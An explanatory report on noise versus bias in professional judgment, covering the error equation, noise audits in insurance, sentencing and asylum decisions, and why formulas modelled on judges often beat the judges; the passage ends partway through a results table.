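# Trading noise for bias when algorithms replace variable human judgment

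## What are noise and bias, and how do they add up to error?

Noise is scatter among judgments of the same case, and bias is a consistent error in one direction. For example, two underwriters, the employees who set an insurer's premiums, might quote $22,000 and $16,000 a year for the same restaurant's application. That gap is noise, because nothing about the restaurant explains it and the premium depends on who handles the application. The insurer could remove the noise by replacing both underwriters with a formula that always quotes $20,000 for that restaurant. But if restaurants of that kind cost the insurer $22,000 a year, the formula is biased, and the insurer loses $2,000 a year on each one.

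In this literature, a judgment is a "measurement in which the instrument is a human mind". Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the phrase from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that popularised most of the vocabulary used here. A "judge" is anyone who makes a judgment, in a courtroom or elsewhere. The same terms apply to a formula, which also turns facts about a case into a number. The criterion is the outcome or trusted standard against which a judgment counts as right or wrong. For a restaurant's insurance premium, it is what restaurants of that kind cost to insure.

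Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, between judges or within one judge over time. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and making more judgments the same way does not reduce it. Conditional bias is systematic error that affects one kind of case or group. An overall average can hide it, as when a formula undercharges restaurants and overcharges shops by amounts that cancel out.

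Psychologists also use both words in other senses. They often call any variability "noise" if they can describe it only with probabilities. Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025), in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, object that whether variability is undesirable depends on the observer. "Bias" usually means a mental mechanism, such as giving too much weight to the first number one hears. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, note that a psychological bias produces statistical bias when judges broadly share it, and noise when it affects them differently.

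### The error equation

Suppose several people judge one case. Each error e is the judgment minus the criterion. Call the average error b, which is the bias, and call what remains of each error r, so that e = b + r. The remainders average zero by construction, and noise² is the average of their squares. Then:

mean squared error = average of (b + r)² = b² + 2b × (average of r) + average of r²

= bias² + noise², because the average of r is zero.

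In the restaurant example, the two quotes have errors of 0 and −6 (in thousands of dollars). Their mean squared error is (0 + 36) / 2 = 18. The bias is −3, and each error is 3 away from that average, so bias² and noise² are both 9. The formula's error is always −2, so its mean squared error is 4, all of it from bias. The insurer is much better off with this formula, though one with a larger consistent error could have left it worse off.

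Noisy errors do not cancel in this sum. A customer who pays too much may leave, and one who pays too little loses the insurer money, even when the two premiums average out correctly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw a stronger conclusion in a passage that Hai-Jew quotes, that reducing noise does as much for overall error as reducing bias "by the same amount". This is exactly true when the amounts are reductions in squared noise and squared bias. When they are in dollars, it is true only if noise and bias start out equal; otherwise, taking a dollar off the larger one reduces error more.

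Squaring the errors is a choice, and it may not match the harm the errors do. It makes one error of $6,000 count as much as thirty-six errors of $1,000, and it treats overcharging and undercharging alike. The equation also needs a true value. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say it does not apply to evaluative judgments, such as how severe a sentence a crime deserves, where no later outcome settles who was right. Observers can still measure how much judges disagree about a sentence.

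### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Judges disagree for more than one reason. Separating the reasons requires a table in which every judge judges every case. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) call this a judge-by-case matrix in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. Here, three invented underwriters price three risks, in thousands of dollars. The last row gives the cost of each kind of risk.

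| | Shop | Warehouse | Restaurant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 15 | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| Boyd | 9 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Cole | 6 | 14 | 22 | 14 |
| Average quote | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Criterion | 9 | 14 | 22 | 15 |

Level noise is the variation in judges' overall averages, since some judges are harsher or set higher prices than others. Ames's average is 2 above the general average of 15, while Boyd's and Cole's are each 1 below it. The squares of these differences are 4, 1 and 1, and their average is 2, so level noise² is 2.

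The average quote for the shop is 10, and adding Ames's usual 2 gives an expected quote of 12. Ames quotes 15. The extra 3 is a pattern error, the part of this judge's response to this case that neither the judge's level nor the case's average explains. The same subtraction gives the pattern errors in the other cells.

| Pattern errors | Shop | Warehouse | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | +3 | −3 | 0 |
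| Boyd | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Cole | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Every row and column adds up to zero, but the squares average 6, which is pattern noise². Total noise² is therefore 2 + 6 = 8. Wahid and colleagues give the general rule as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where system noise is all the noise among people who are supposed to be interchangeable. Calculating directly from the quotes gives the same total. Their average squared distance from the case average is 14 for the shop, 2 for the warehouse and 8 for the restaurant, and the mean of these is 8.

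Pattern noise is easy to overlook because judges with the same average can still have a lot of it. Boyd and Cole both average $14,000, but Cole asks $6,000 more than Boyd for the restaurant and $3,000 less for the shop. They also rank the risks differently, with Boyd asking the most for the warehouse. Telling one of them to be stricter would not remove these differences.

Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from one time to another, caused by fatigue, mood or time pressure. The table cannot separate it from stable differences of opinion because each underwriter priced each risk only once. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein count occasion noise as part of pattern noise and call the remainder stable pattern noise. To measure the two separately, an insurer would have to give underwriters the same files again weeks later without telling them. If second quotes typically differed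 from first quotes by 2, occasion noise² would be about 2²/2 = 2 (halved because both quotes vary), leaving roughly 4 of the 6 in pattern noise² as stable pattern noise. This estimate is rough because, in such a small table, some occasion noise also affects the underwriters' averages.

Researchers had ways to make this split long before the 2021 book. Generalizability theory, which psychometricians set out in the early 1970s, divides the variance of test scores among raters, tasks and occasions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains that differences in raters' severity don't matter when every rater scores every case and the scores only have to rank the cases, but do matter once there is a pass mark or a price. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, found 14 studies of noise among physicians, none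 of which called it noise. The usual terms in medicine are inter-rater reliability (agreement between people) and intra-rater reliability (one person's agreement with himself or herself). The review equates inter-rater reliability with level noise and intra-rater reliability with pattern noise, which is too simple, because Boyd and Cole disagree with each other but have no level difference.

The criterion row lets us calculate the bias. The underwriters as a group overcharge the shop and the warehouse by 1 each and undercharge the restaurant by 2, so the average of their squared biases is 2. Adding this to the noise term of 8 gives 10, which is the mean squared error of the nine quotes. The error equation holds for each case, so over a mixed set of cases the bias term has to be the average of the squared biases. Squaring the average bias instead leaves out the conditional bias. Here the average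 quote and the average cost are both 15, so the average bias is zero and the equation would give a mean squared error of only 8.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on whose judgments are in the set. Suppose the insurer dismisses Boyd and Cole and sends everything to Ames. Ames's quotes don't change, but their average error is +2, so what was level noise in the group is now the company's bias. For this reason, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of committees and hiring pipelines, uses "bias" for all error that stays with an evaluator and "noise" only for occasion noise. This report follows Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's terms, but the same shift happens with algorithms. When a single formula handles every case, as Ames does, its peculiarities become those of the whole system.

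Adding judges reduces only the errors they do not share. In Arbuzov's model, twelve evaluators have individual biases that correlate at 0.9 because they trained alike. Averaging their judgments removes only about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel stays almost as biased as one person. Its occasion noise, however, falls to 0.29 of one person's, which makes it much more consistent.

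### Measuring noise without the right answer

Noise can be calculated without the criterion row in the first table, because all the noise figures came from the quotes alone. Subtracting one judgment of a case from another cancels the true value. The average judgment still includes the true value, so calculating the $2,000 shortfall on restaurants requires the criterion row.

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the point with a shooting range. Someone looking at the back of a target, where no bull's-eye is marked, can easily tell a tight cluster of holes from a wide scatter, but can't tell whether the tight cluster is near the centre.

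A noise audit measures how much people disagree when they independently judge the same cases. It is practical because it doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so an insurer doesn't have to wait years for claims to come in. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the procedure is to give interchangeable employees a realistic case, ask each for a precise number, and look at the spread. Collins, in *Noise*, an online textbook chapter, shows a common way to score the spread, which is to divide the gap between two judgments by their average, then average the results over all pairs of judges. Prices of $200 and $400, for example, differ by 200/300, or about 67%. Executives at one insurer expected a figure near 10%, but the audit found about 55%.

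*Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* reports Kahneman's position that inconsistency shows that error is present, but consistency does not show that it is absent. If two premiums for the same restaurant differ, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even if they match. A fixed formula would therefore score zero on a noise audit whatever premiums it set.

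### Reliability and validity

Testing specialists make the same distinction with the older terms reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same case agree, and validity is how well judgments track what they are meant to measure. Low reliability limits validity. As Kahneman said in a 2018 talk covered by Relihan in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, noise "sets a ceiling about how accurate you can be". High reliability raises that ceiling but doesn't guarantee that judgments will come close to it.

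Kishore built a simulated example in which scores are consistent but biased. The data represent 120 written requests by learners of English, each scored from 0 to 5 by three language models, with four wordings of the instructions and five repetitions. Kishore made the models' scores rise with the length of the request more than human raters' scores did. Repeated scores agreed almost perfectly (.91 to .94, where 1 is complete agreement). The averaged model scores also correlated at .88 with the human average and had nearly the same mean. The bias appeared only when Kishore regressed the difference between model and human scores on length, which showed that the models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The reliability statistics had treated the score differences caused by this shared bias as real differences in quality. Because the data are artificial, the example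 shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports a similar case with a real model. Zhu used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an LLM judge, a large language model that scores other work. It checked short science answers against ten-item lists for which Zhu knew the correct verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The match was partly luck, because the model's errors happened to cluster in a way that kept its coefficient up. Still, nobody could have told from the coefficient that the model credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked while missing only 0.1% of the items they contained. Nearly all its error was leniency, which could be detected only by comparing its verdicts with the correct ones.

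Correlation with a criterion, the usual measure of validity, ignores any constant offset. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, the models' correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56, but their average severity differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. An exploratory check suggested that severity also changed with the quality of the essay, which would make part of it conditional bias. A school that chose a model by its correlation would not have seen the difference in severity or its possible link to essay quality.

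### Where an algorithm's bias comes from

In the talk that Relihan covered, Kahneman said the main advantage of algorithms over people is that they are free of noise, meaning that an algorithm given the same problem twice gives the same answer. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, agrees, and adds that an algorithm can discriminate because of its inputs or because of what its designers ask it to predict. The underwriting example shows three ways that bias of any kind can enter an algorithm.

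One source of bias is the training labels, the past answers the algorithm learns from. A formula fitted to the quotes of Ames, Boyd and Cole would learn something close to their averages, which would remove their noise but still charge restaurants $2,000 too little. Another is the target. If the insurer has the formula predict how many claims a customer will file, because claims are easy to count, the formula will undercharge any business whose claims are rare but enormous. The third is missing inputs. If the application form has no box for deep fryers, the formula has to give every restaurant the same price, which may be right on average but too low for those with fryers and too high for the rest.

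Chance can also produce bias. A formula fitted to a different sample of old policies would have come out somewhat different, and machine-learning texts call that sensitivity variance. Collins warns against confusing variance with noise in judgment, even though the diagrams look alike. The insurer uses only one formula, so any errors caused by chance features of its sample recur in every similar case.

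Kahneman's remark also applies only to a fixed formula with fixed inputs. Some algorithms, including language models in their usual settings, use random numbers each time they run. They can give two different answers to the same case and still make a consistent error across all their answers.

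## How variable are human judges, and is all of that variation error?

In company audits, two professionals who priced the same file have typically differed by 40% to 60% of their average figure. If a question has a correct answer, as in medical diagnosis, nearly all such variation is error. If the answer depends partly on values, as in criminal sentencing, the variation shows that judges are inconsistent but not how much of it is error.

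### How a noise audit works

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the audit procedure in an appendix to their book. The organisation picks a unit of interchangeable employees and a task they can do from written information. Respected experts then write the test cases, since colleagues will look for flaws in them if the results are embarrassing. Before the audit, the organisation's leaders record how much disagreement they expect, how much they would accept, and what a misjudgment of, say, 15% would cost. This makes it hard for them to claim afterwards that they expected the results.

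Everyone in the unit judges the cases at the same time, without discussing them. The organisers call the exercise a study of decision-making, avoid the word "noise", and promise that nobody in the organisation will see any individual's answers. After the last case, participants fill in a questionnaire about which facts influenced them most. Their replies might show that half the unit treats an old claim as a warning and the other half ignores it.

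The analysts then calculate each case's noise index, the average percentage gap between two participants:

noise index = average over all pairs of |x − y| / ((x + y) / 2)

The three invented underwriters in the previous section, Ames, Boyd and Cole, quoted the restaurant $22,000, $16,000 and $22,000. Ames and Boyd differ by $6,000, which is 32% of their $19,000 average. Boyd and Cole also differ by 32%, and Ames and Cole by 0%. The mean of the three percentages is 21%, but the median is 32%, so it matters which one a report uses. The index is easy to explain to executives, but unlike squared noise it does not divide neatly into level noise and pattern noise.

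### What the company audits found

Kahneman, Rosenfield, Gandhi and colleagues (2016), in a Harvard Business Review article also called *Noise*, described audits in two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day assigning dollar values to two to four of them. Executives expected differences of 5% to 10%. The actual index ranged from 34% to 62% across the six cases in the first firm and from 46% to 70% across the four in the second.

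The insurance audit in the 2021 book covered both underwriters and claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will eventually cost. The insurer's executives expected two professionals' figures for the same case to differ by 10%, which was also the typical guess among 828 senior executives from various industries. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, as when one quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700.

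| Group | People | Cases | Difference between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First firm, 2016 article | about 70 | 6 | mean 48% |
| Claims adjusters, 2021 book | 68 | 6 | median 43% |
| Second firm, 2016 article | about 50 | 4 | mean 60% |
| Underwriters, 2021 book | 48 | 4 | median 55% |

The case counts for the insurer come from the book's endnotes; its main text gives five cases for each group. The matching numbers of people and cases suggest that the article and the book describe the same two audits, one reporting means and the other medians, although the article refers to two organisations. If so, the table contains two results, not four. The samples are also small. The 48 underwriters made 86 judgments, fewer than two each on average, which is too few to distinguish an underwriter who always charges a lot from one who disliked a particular risk.

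Valuations also varied widely in a separate audit at an investment firm. Its managers asked 42 experienced investors to value one stock from the same page of accounts, and Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report a median difference of 41% between valuations.

Experience did not make people agree much more. The 2016 article reports that people with at least five years in the job differed by an average of 46% in the first firm and 62% in the second, about the same as for everyone. Its explanation is that people learn to agree when they get quick and clear feedback, as drivers and chess players do. An underwriter seldom finds out what the right premium would have been.

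One senior executive at the insurer estimated that noise in underwriting cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year, counting both the customers lost to high quotes and the losses on low ones. Nobody could check this estimate against the correct premiums because nobody knew them.

### Sentencing and asylum

The most detailed audit in the book concerns American federal judges. Kevin Clancy, John Bartolomeo and colleagues published it in 1981, when these judges had wide discretion over sentences. They gave 208 judges the same sixteen invented cases of robbery or fraud, which varied in details such as whether the defendant had a criminal record. Each judge sentenced them all in ninety minutes. All the judges chose prison in only three cases. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge gave fifteen years.

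The average sentence over all the cases was 7.0 years. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate from the published variances that the sentences for a typical case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. If sentences follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ on such a case by 3.8 years on average (1.128 standard deviations). Differences between the cases account for 56% of the variance in sentences, level noise for 21% and pattern noise for 23%. This split assumes that a harsh judge adds the same number of years to every sentence. Kahneman and his coauthors think it more likely that harshness adds a percentage, in which case some of the apparent pattern noise is really level noise.

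Studies like this one, which use written vignettes, isolate disagreement because every judge sees the same case. Court records cannot isolate it, since a real case normally goes to one judge, but they show how judges behave when their decisions affect real people.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 asylum decisions by 225 American immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another, in the same building, to 88%. Those are the two extremes, but the rest of the court was also far from uniform. Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or below the court's average. (If the average were 40%, that would mean below 20% or above 60%.)

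Judges within one court can be compared because clerks assign them cases at random. With enough cases, each judge gets an equivalent mix of strong and weak claims, so the claims cannot explain a large gap between judges. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects federal immigration records, makes this argument in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. The argument does not hold between courts. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* notes that Chinese applicants won more than 65% of their cases and Mexican applicants only 15%, so a judge's grant rate depends heavily on who lives nearby. Chance also matters when a judge has heard few cases. Over 100 cases, a judge who grants half of all claims in the long run will often have a rate about five percentage points above or below that.

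Grant rates also reveal only part of the disagreement. They capture differences in how often judges grant cases (level noise), but not differences in which cases they grant (pattern noise). If the two Miami judges had heard the same 100 Colombians, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. But two judges who each grant 50% might agree on every case or on none, and their grant rates would be the same either way.

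More recent figures are as extreme, but they are harder to interpret. TRAC found grant rates between 4.8% and 97.1% among San Francisco's immigration judges in the six years to August 2025. Its next edition, TRAC (2026), pools decisions from fiscal 2021 to June 2026, when the government fired many judges and national policy changed sharply. According to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026), judges denied 50% of the claims they decided in June 2024 and 94% in June 2026. Two judges who sat in different years could therefore have very different rates without disagreeing about any case. When judges deny 94% of claims overall, their individual rates can also differ much less, but this greater agreement would not make the denials correct.

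Sentencing allows a direct comparison between vignettes and court records. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suspect that real courts are noisier than the 1981 vignette study, because its judges saw simple cases one after another, which helps consistency, and real cases contain more details to disagree about. But a study they cite of actual sentences from 1986 and 1987, by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith, found an expected difference between judges of 17%, or 4.9 months. The comparable figure from the vignettes, using level noise alone, is about 2.7 years, or 39% of the average sentence. The two studies covered different crimes, and the vignette study drew judges from the whole country, including a harsher South. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that vignettes understate level noise. Pattern noise could be larger or smaller in real courts than in the vignettes, and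 it can't be determined from these records.

### When experts judge the same case twice

People also disagree with themselves. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen asked software professionals to estimate how long various tasks would take, then later gave them some of the same tasks again without telling them. The two estimates typically differed by 71%. Collins adds that the correlation between them was .7. Both figures can be true because the correlation can stay fairly high as long as people give larger estimates for large tasks than for small ones, even if their two estimates for the same task differ by many hours.

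Collins also checked a study in which pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, and read the correlation between their ratings as .63, not the .61 reported in the 2016 article.

Studies that ask experts to judge the same case twice are difficult to run, because an expert who recognises a case will tend to repeat the earlier answer. Robert Ashton reviewed 41 studies of professionals' consistency with themselves, many of which collected both judgments in a single session. The experts in those studies mostly agreed with themselves, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein regard as unsurprising. Ashton noted that none of the 41 studies had set out to measure this kind of noise.

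### Is some of the disagreement legitimate?

Judges may know things that the file leaves out. An underwriter might have learned from experience which local builders cut corners, and an immigration judge hears testimony that never reaches a database. In a noise audit everyone has the same facts about the case, so only background knowledge can differ. If one underwriter's knowledge makes her quote better than her colleagues' quotes, the gap still reflects error in theirs. But the sensible remedy is to give everyone her information, because averaging her quote with theirs would waste some of it.

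Testimony is a better reason to doubt the court records, but only in single cases, where it can explain why a judge turned down an applicant who looked deserving on paper. Because random assignment spreads convincing and unconvincing witnesses evenly among judges, testimony cannot explain why one judge in a building grants 5% of claims and another 88%.

Disagreement about values is harder to dismiss as error. In the 1981 study, judges who thought the main purpose of prison was rehabilitation gave shorter sentences than those who emphasised deterrence or keeping offenders off the streets. These are all respectable views, and no later event will show which judge was right. Partly for this reason, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation, which excludes the welcome differences among film critics, wine tasters and rival research teams. They also grant that some variation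 among judges may be useful if it starts a debate that changes the law.

Their reply is that a defendant doesn't get to choose between philosophies of punishment. A clerk assigns the case, and the sentence depends on the views of the judge who receives it. This is a strong argument that the system is unfair, since even someone who thinks both sentences defensible can object to choosing between them by lottery, but it doesn't show that either sentence is wrong. In their calculations, they treat the average sentence as the just one, though they say plainly that this assumption is false. A judge far from the average may be correcting an injustice in the other judges' sentences.

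The US Sentencing Commission faced this problem when it wrote guidelines in the 1980s to make sentences more uniform. Its members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, so they based the guidelines largely on average past sentences, without settling what sentences should be. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the expected difference between judges' sentences then fell from 17% to 11%.

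For similar reasons, *Refugee Roulette* rejects quotas that would force judges towards the same grant rate, and recommends better training and stronger appeals. It does so even though Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that grant rates varied with a judge's gender and earlier career, which have nothing to do with the applicant.

A third doubt is whether people in an audit judge the cases as they judge real ones. An underwriter who knows that no customer will receive the quote may take less care, or may skip a conversation with a colleague that would have settled a question. Kahneman and his co-authors answer that the firms' own experts wrote the cases, that executives accepted the results, and that simplified cases should produce less disagreement than real ones. The first two points show that the cases looked realistic, but not that people treated them like real ones. The third is a guess,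 and the sentencing figures above do not support it.

The 2016 article opens with a customer who accidentally submitted the same application to two offices of a financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. The incident shows that such gaps can occur in ordinary work, but not how common they are. A firm could learn more by adding duplicate files to its normal queue.

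### How much of the variation is error?

Changes within one person are the safest to count as error, because someone who estimates the same task twice has the same facts and, in all likelihood, the same values. If these changes are random, a correlation of .7 between the two rounds means about 30% of the variance in the software estimates came from inconsistency within individuals. For the pathologists, with a correlation of .63, the share is about 37%. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this by asking people to guess twice at questions with known answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. A second guess made straight away helped about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else, and one made three weeks later helped a third as much.

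Differences between people are also error when there is a correct answer, as in Sibony's example of a medical diagnosis in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. When the judgments are numbers, the gap between them also sets a minimum for their total error. If two forecasts of a cost differ by $40,000, their errors add up to at least $40,000, whatever the cost turns out to be.

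The insurer's figures fit this case closely but not exactly. A premium depends on both the risk and how much the company wants the business, so some of the underwriters' 55% may reflect a strategy that management never spelled out. A claims adjuster's estimate can influence the settlement it predicts, because the same adjuster then negotiates with that figure as a goal. Two people with the same injury could therefore receive different sums, and both estimates would look accurate in the company's records.

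In sentencing, noise can account for at most the 44% of variance that comes from differences between judges. It accounts for at least the part caused by mood, fatigue and other passing influences, which the 1981 study could not measure because each judge saw each case only once. The share that is error lies between these limits, depending on how much room the law should leave for a judge's own view of punishment. The other 56%, which reflects how the average judge distinguished one case from another, may also contain error. If most judges were too hard on the same kind of defendant, the 56% would include that shared bias.

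## Why does a model of a judge often beat the judge?

A formula fitted to someone's past judgments often predicts outcomes slightly better than that person does, because it applies the person's usual rule the same way every time. The person drifts from that rule when tired, hurried or distracted. Psychologists call such a formula a bootstrapping model, because judges who use one seem to pull themselves up by their bootstraps.

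Building one takes a set of judgments but no outcomes. Suppose Boyd, one of the invented underwriters from earlier, has priced 200 restaurants. An analyst lists the facts on each application form, which are the cues, and runs a regression, a calculation that finds the weights on those facts that reproduce Boyd's quotes most closely. The result might be:

quote = $4,000 + $50 × floor area in square metres + $3,000 if there is a deep fryer

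Boyd may have quoted $15,000 for one 200-square-metre restaurant with a fryer and $19,000 for another a month later. The formula gives $17,000 for both, and the insurer can apply it to new restaurants without asking Boyd. AI developers do something similar when they train a reward model to stand in for human raters. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a guide for forecasters, recommends modelling five to ten experts on more than 100 real cases, using no more than about five cues.

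Bootstrapping suits work in which people seldom learn how their cases ended, such as judging which callers to a suicide prevention centre are in most danger. Where good records exist, a formula fitted to the outcomes themselves usually does better. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 comparisons between experts and formulas of that kind. According to Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the formula matched or beat the expert every time. More surprisingly, a formula may beat an expert even when it is fitted only to that expert's judgments, as in bootstrapping.

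### Clinicians against their own formulas

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg tested this with data Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (losing touch with reality) or neurosis (distress without losing touch). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only the patient's 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings and checked both the ratings and the formula against the diagnoses.

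The typical psychologist's ratings correlated at .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's at .31. The formulas beat 25 of the 29 psychologists, or 86%. (Dawes's accounts of the study give 26, but Goldberg's own figures show 25.) The margins were small, ranging from a loss of .01 to a gain of .07.

The formulas were also usually more accurate than the judges on new patients. When Goldberg fitted them to 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, they were more accurate in 79% of the comparisons. When he fitted them to only 86 patients, the figure was still 72%.

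The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at .35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than a formula fitted to that mean, which correlated at .33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little left to improve. But to use the mean rating, a hospital would need all 29 psychologists to rate every patient, whereas it could apply the formula with only the test scores.

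### The lens model equation

Replacing a judge with a formula has two opposite effects. It removes random variation, which can only hurt accuracy. It also removes anything the judge does that a weighted sum of cues can't reproduce, and some of that may be right. The lens model equation, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a judge viewing the world through a lens of cues, shows which effect is larger:

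r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement: the correlation between the judgments and the criterion |
| R_e | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion |
| R_s | How closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judgments |
| G | The correlation between those two weighted sums, which is high when the judge weights the cues well |
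| C | The correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, which is high when the judge has insight that the formula lacks |

The equation follows from splitting each side into two parts. Put the judgments and the criterion on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

judgment = R_s × (judge's weighted sum) + √(1 − R_s²) × (judge's remainder)

criterion = R_e × (best weighted sum) + √(1 − R_e²) × (criterion's remainder)

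The correlation between two standardized quantities is the average of their product. Multiplying these lines gives four products. Two of them average zero because regression always leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues. The averages of the other two are the terms of the equation.

The bootstrapping model keeps the judge's weighted sum and discards the remainder. Its correlation with the criterion is therefore G·R_e, and its gain over the judge is:

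G·R_e − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

If a judge has G = .8, R_e = .7 and R_s = .75, the model scores .8 × .7 = .56 whatever C is. The first part of the judge's score is .56 × .75 = .42. The second part is C times the product of the two square roots, which is .47. The second part adds .05 when C is .1, so the judge scores .47, less than the model, but it adds .19 when C is .4, which raises the judge's score to .61, more than the model. The two scores are equal when C is about .30.

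A high C means the judge's departures from the formula tend to be right. Boyd might know that a fryer in a timber building is far more dangerous than the fryer and the timber would suggest separately, or might visit the premises and smell gas, which no form records. Meehl called such facts "broken leg cues", and Armstrong gives the example of a racehorse whose broken leg justifies overriding any formula that omits it. Switching to the formula removes Boyd's noise but also loses this knowledge, which creates a conditional bias because the insurer then undercharges every restaurant with a fryer in a timber building.

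R_s is often called "consistency", which can mislead. Someone who follows a complicated rule perfectly will have a low R_s if a weighted sum can't reproduce the rule, even though their judgments contain no noise. But if all the judge's departures from the weighted sum are random, C is zero and the model beats the judge whenever G·R_e is positive.

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was .68, R_e .46, R_s .77 and C .08. Removing the psychologist's inconsistency raised accuracy by about .07, and discarding the remaining insight lowered it by about .05, for an observed net gain of .03 after rounding. For the averaged judgments of all 29 psychologists, R_s rose to .89 and C to .13, so removing inconsistency added .04 and discarding insight subtracted .05.

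Fitting a separate formula to each psychologist also leaves much of the noise between them, because each formula is perfectly consistent but the 29 formulas can still give different results for the same patient. A hospital could remove those differences by using one formula for every patient, but accuracy would then depend on whose formula it chose, since the formulas' correlations with the diagnoses ranged from .16 to .43. Goldberg found no dependable way to identify the best formula without the diagnoses. The psychologists with the highest R_s were no more accurate than the rest.

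### Does the formula distil expertise?

In 1970, the usual explanation of bootstrapping was that experts apply sound principles inconsistently, and that the formula extracts those principles. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who had argued this himself, then tried using formulas with random weights as a comparison, an idea that had at first seemed absurd to him. For each task, his assistant drew 10,000 sets of weights, fixing only the direction of each cue so that, for example, better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. Dawes concluded that his earlier explanation was wrong.

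Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gave the results for five tasks as correlations with the criterion:

| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
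| The same kind of grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | — |

Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five tasks and came within .01 of them in a fourth. Equal weights, where the cues are put on a common scale and added up, beat the models in all five. They also beat weights fitted to real outcomes in the three student tasks, where the samples were too small to estimate the weights well.

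This happens because a formula's predictions depend little on its exact weights. If two cues are unrelated, and one formula counts the first cue double while another counts the second double, their predictions still correlate at .80. The predictions agree even more closely when the cues rise and fall together, as grades and test scores do. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this, because a formula loses little accuracy when its weights are some way from the best ones.

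A model can therefore beat its judge without having captured any special skill at weighing evidence. People still have to choose good cues and the right direction for each, as Dawes did for his random formulas. He also described a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

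The ellipse study is a partial exception. Experimenters had assigned each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and colour. Participants practised on 180 ellipses a day for 11 days and were told the correct value after every guess, which is feedback few professionals get. Models of the participants scored .89 and random weights .84, so the participants had learned something about the weights.

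In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) repeated the random-weights test on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall ratings and several mechanical combinations of the seven ratings correlated with supervisors' later ratings of job performance. For random weights, they averaged the correlations over 10,000 runs.

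| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
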